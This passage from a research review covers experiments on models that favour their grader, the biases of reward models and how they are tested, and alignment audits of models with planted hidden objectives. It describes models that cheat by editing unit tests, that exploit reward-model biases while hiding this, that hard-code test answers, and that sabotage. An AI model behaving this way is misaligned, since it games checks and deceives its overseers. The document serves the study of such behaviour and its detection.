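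To test the method where the right answer was known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. In the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers note that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. Its gaps still moved towards the user, so a change in the gap seems more reliable than its sign.

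They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the unit tests. The grader gap for list comprehensions, averaged over the three other parties, rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention this form of cheating, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit test files.

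A gap of zero is harder to interpret because a finetuned model sometimes fails to recall the documents during a task. The evidence about training stages comes from a single run. The method shows that behaviour depends on a belief about the grader, but it doesn't locate that belief in the network.

Højmark and colleagues cite internal evidence from Anthropic on a different model, Claude Fable 5. Probes found separate representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests the model uses the representation, but the experiment did not test what the model does when the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's.

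### Reward models

Many language models learn from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to score them as people would. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, length becomes a cause of the language model's reward, even though it was only a correlate of quality for the people who made the comparisons.

Researchers have documented biases towards length, formatting and flattery in many reward models. The paper on *reward-lens* tests two public models, Skywork and ArmoRM, for these biases, using pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in, say, length. Skywork gave lower scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers. ArmoRM gave higher scores to formatted answers, and length barely affected its scores. Both penalised flattering agreement with a false claim.

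Each of these results rests on two or three pairs, so the effect size can mislead. It is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Differences of −1.0 and −1.4 give an effect of about −4, while differences of −5.0 and −0.2 give about −0.8, even though their average is further from zero. The paper treats the results as rough indications.

It also looks for directions in Skywork's activations that correspond to concepts such as verbosity, and adds them to the activations to see whether the score changes. Adding the verbosity direction raised the score, even though Skywork had penalised longer answers. Adding the directions for confidence and hedging, which are roughly opposites, also raised it. Perhaps all these directions share something else that raises the score, such as fluent writing. The experiment shows that the directions can affect the score,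 but not that they represent the concepts they are named after.

The patching experiments copy activations between a preferred answer and a rejected one. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, so one can also calculate each component's direct contribution to the score. The paper compares these contributions with the effects of patching across 64 components. Over three pairs of answers for each model, the average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In Skywork, the last layers made the largest direct contributions, but patching them had almost no effect. In the pair chosen for helpfulness, patching the first layer had the largest effect.

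The paper attributes this to redundancy, with other components compensating for a patched one. Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last block of neurons, because only a final rescaling comes after it. The patching procedure may be responsible. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter answer, but the score depends only on the last position. When the source answer is shorter than the one being patched, the copying stops before that position, so patching the last block cannot change the score.

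The first-layer effect of 30.3 points is also suspiciously large, since preferred and rejected answers to helpfulness questions differed by only 6.4 points on average. Copying activations from one answer onto unrelated words in another may simply have disrupted the model.

The two answers in this experiment differ in many ways, so even a flawless version of it would not show which features a reward model responds to. To test for length, researchers would patch between a short and a long version of the same answer, and then between a good and a bad answer of equal length.

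The *reward-lens* library includes a check for the unnatural states that make patches misleading. It measures how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It treats a distant state as suspect if the patch had a large effect, and as harmless if the effect was small. The paper describes this check but reports no results from it. The check would be too strict for the three-neuron network, where it would flag both the good patch and the misleading one.

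*SteerRM* (2026) uses internal features, found with sparse autoencoders, to reduce biases in existing reward models, such as a preference for certain formatting, without training new models.

### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can test whether an audit uncovers hidden objectives by planting one in a model and having other people look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

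Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded it for exploiting 46 of these biases. This second stage did not include five others, which the researchers used as a test.

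Training could have taught the model either 46 separate habits or a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly. Only the general tendency should make it exploit the five held-out biases more after the second stage, and the replicated model did exploit them more. The documents alone do not explain the increase, even if reading about a habit encourages it, because the model had already read them before the second stage. A stronger test would be to give a second copy of the model documents saying that reward models score these features poorly, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders.

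The researchers finally trained the model to hide its objective, and it almost stopped revealing it under questioning. It also didn't reveal the objective when they made it write the user's side of the conversation, a technique that had occasionally worked before this training. A sparse autoencoder still found a feature inside the network that became active whenever the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds to chemistry, technology and machine learning, so its meaning is not obvious. Removing the feature and checking whether the model stops exploiting biases would show whether that behavior depends on it.

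Human audits are hard to repeat because investigators cannot take part again once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents from Anthropic that carry out audits instead, and these also found a planted goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such an agent to compare 13 sets of tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inserting fixed answers to pass tests, and had also been trained not to reveal it.

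The agent could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or edited activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment. On models with stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by almost 4 points.

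Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of the tools' findings. In the models that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features for programming competitions and their input formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The same tool was useful with another group of models, which was quietly hostile to laws on AI. The agent noticed this hostility in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The features prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and the models' answers revealed the behaviour.

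These success rates show little about false alarms, because one correct guess counts as a success even if the other nine are wrong. A smaller study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence on false alarms because it included two harmless models. It reports that a person working with an auditing agent flagged neither of them and identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which makes them easier to catch than the models in *AuditBench*.
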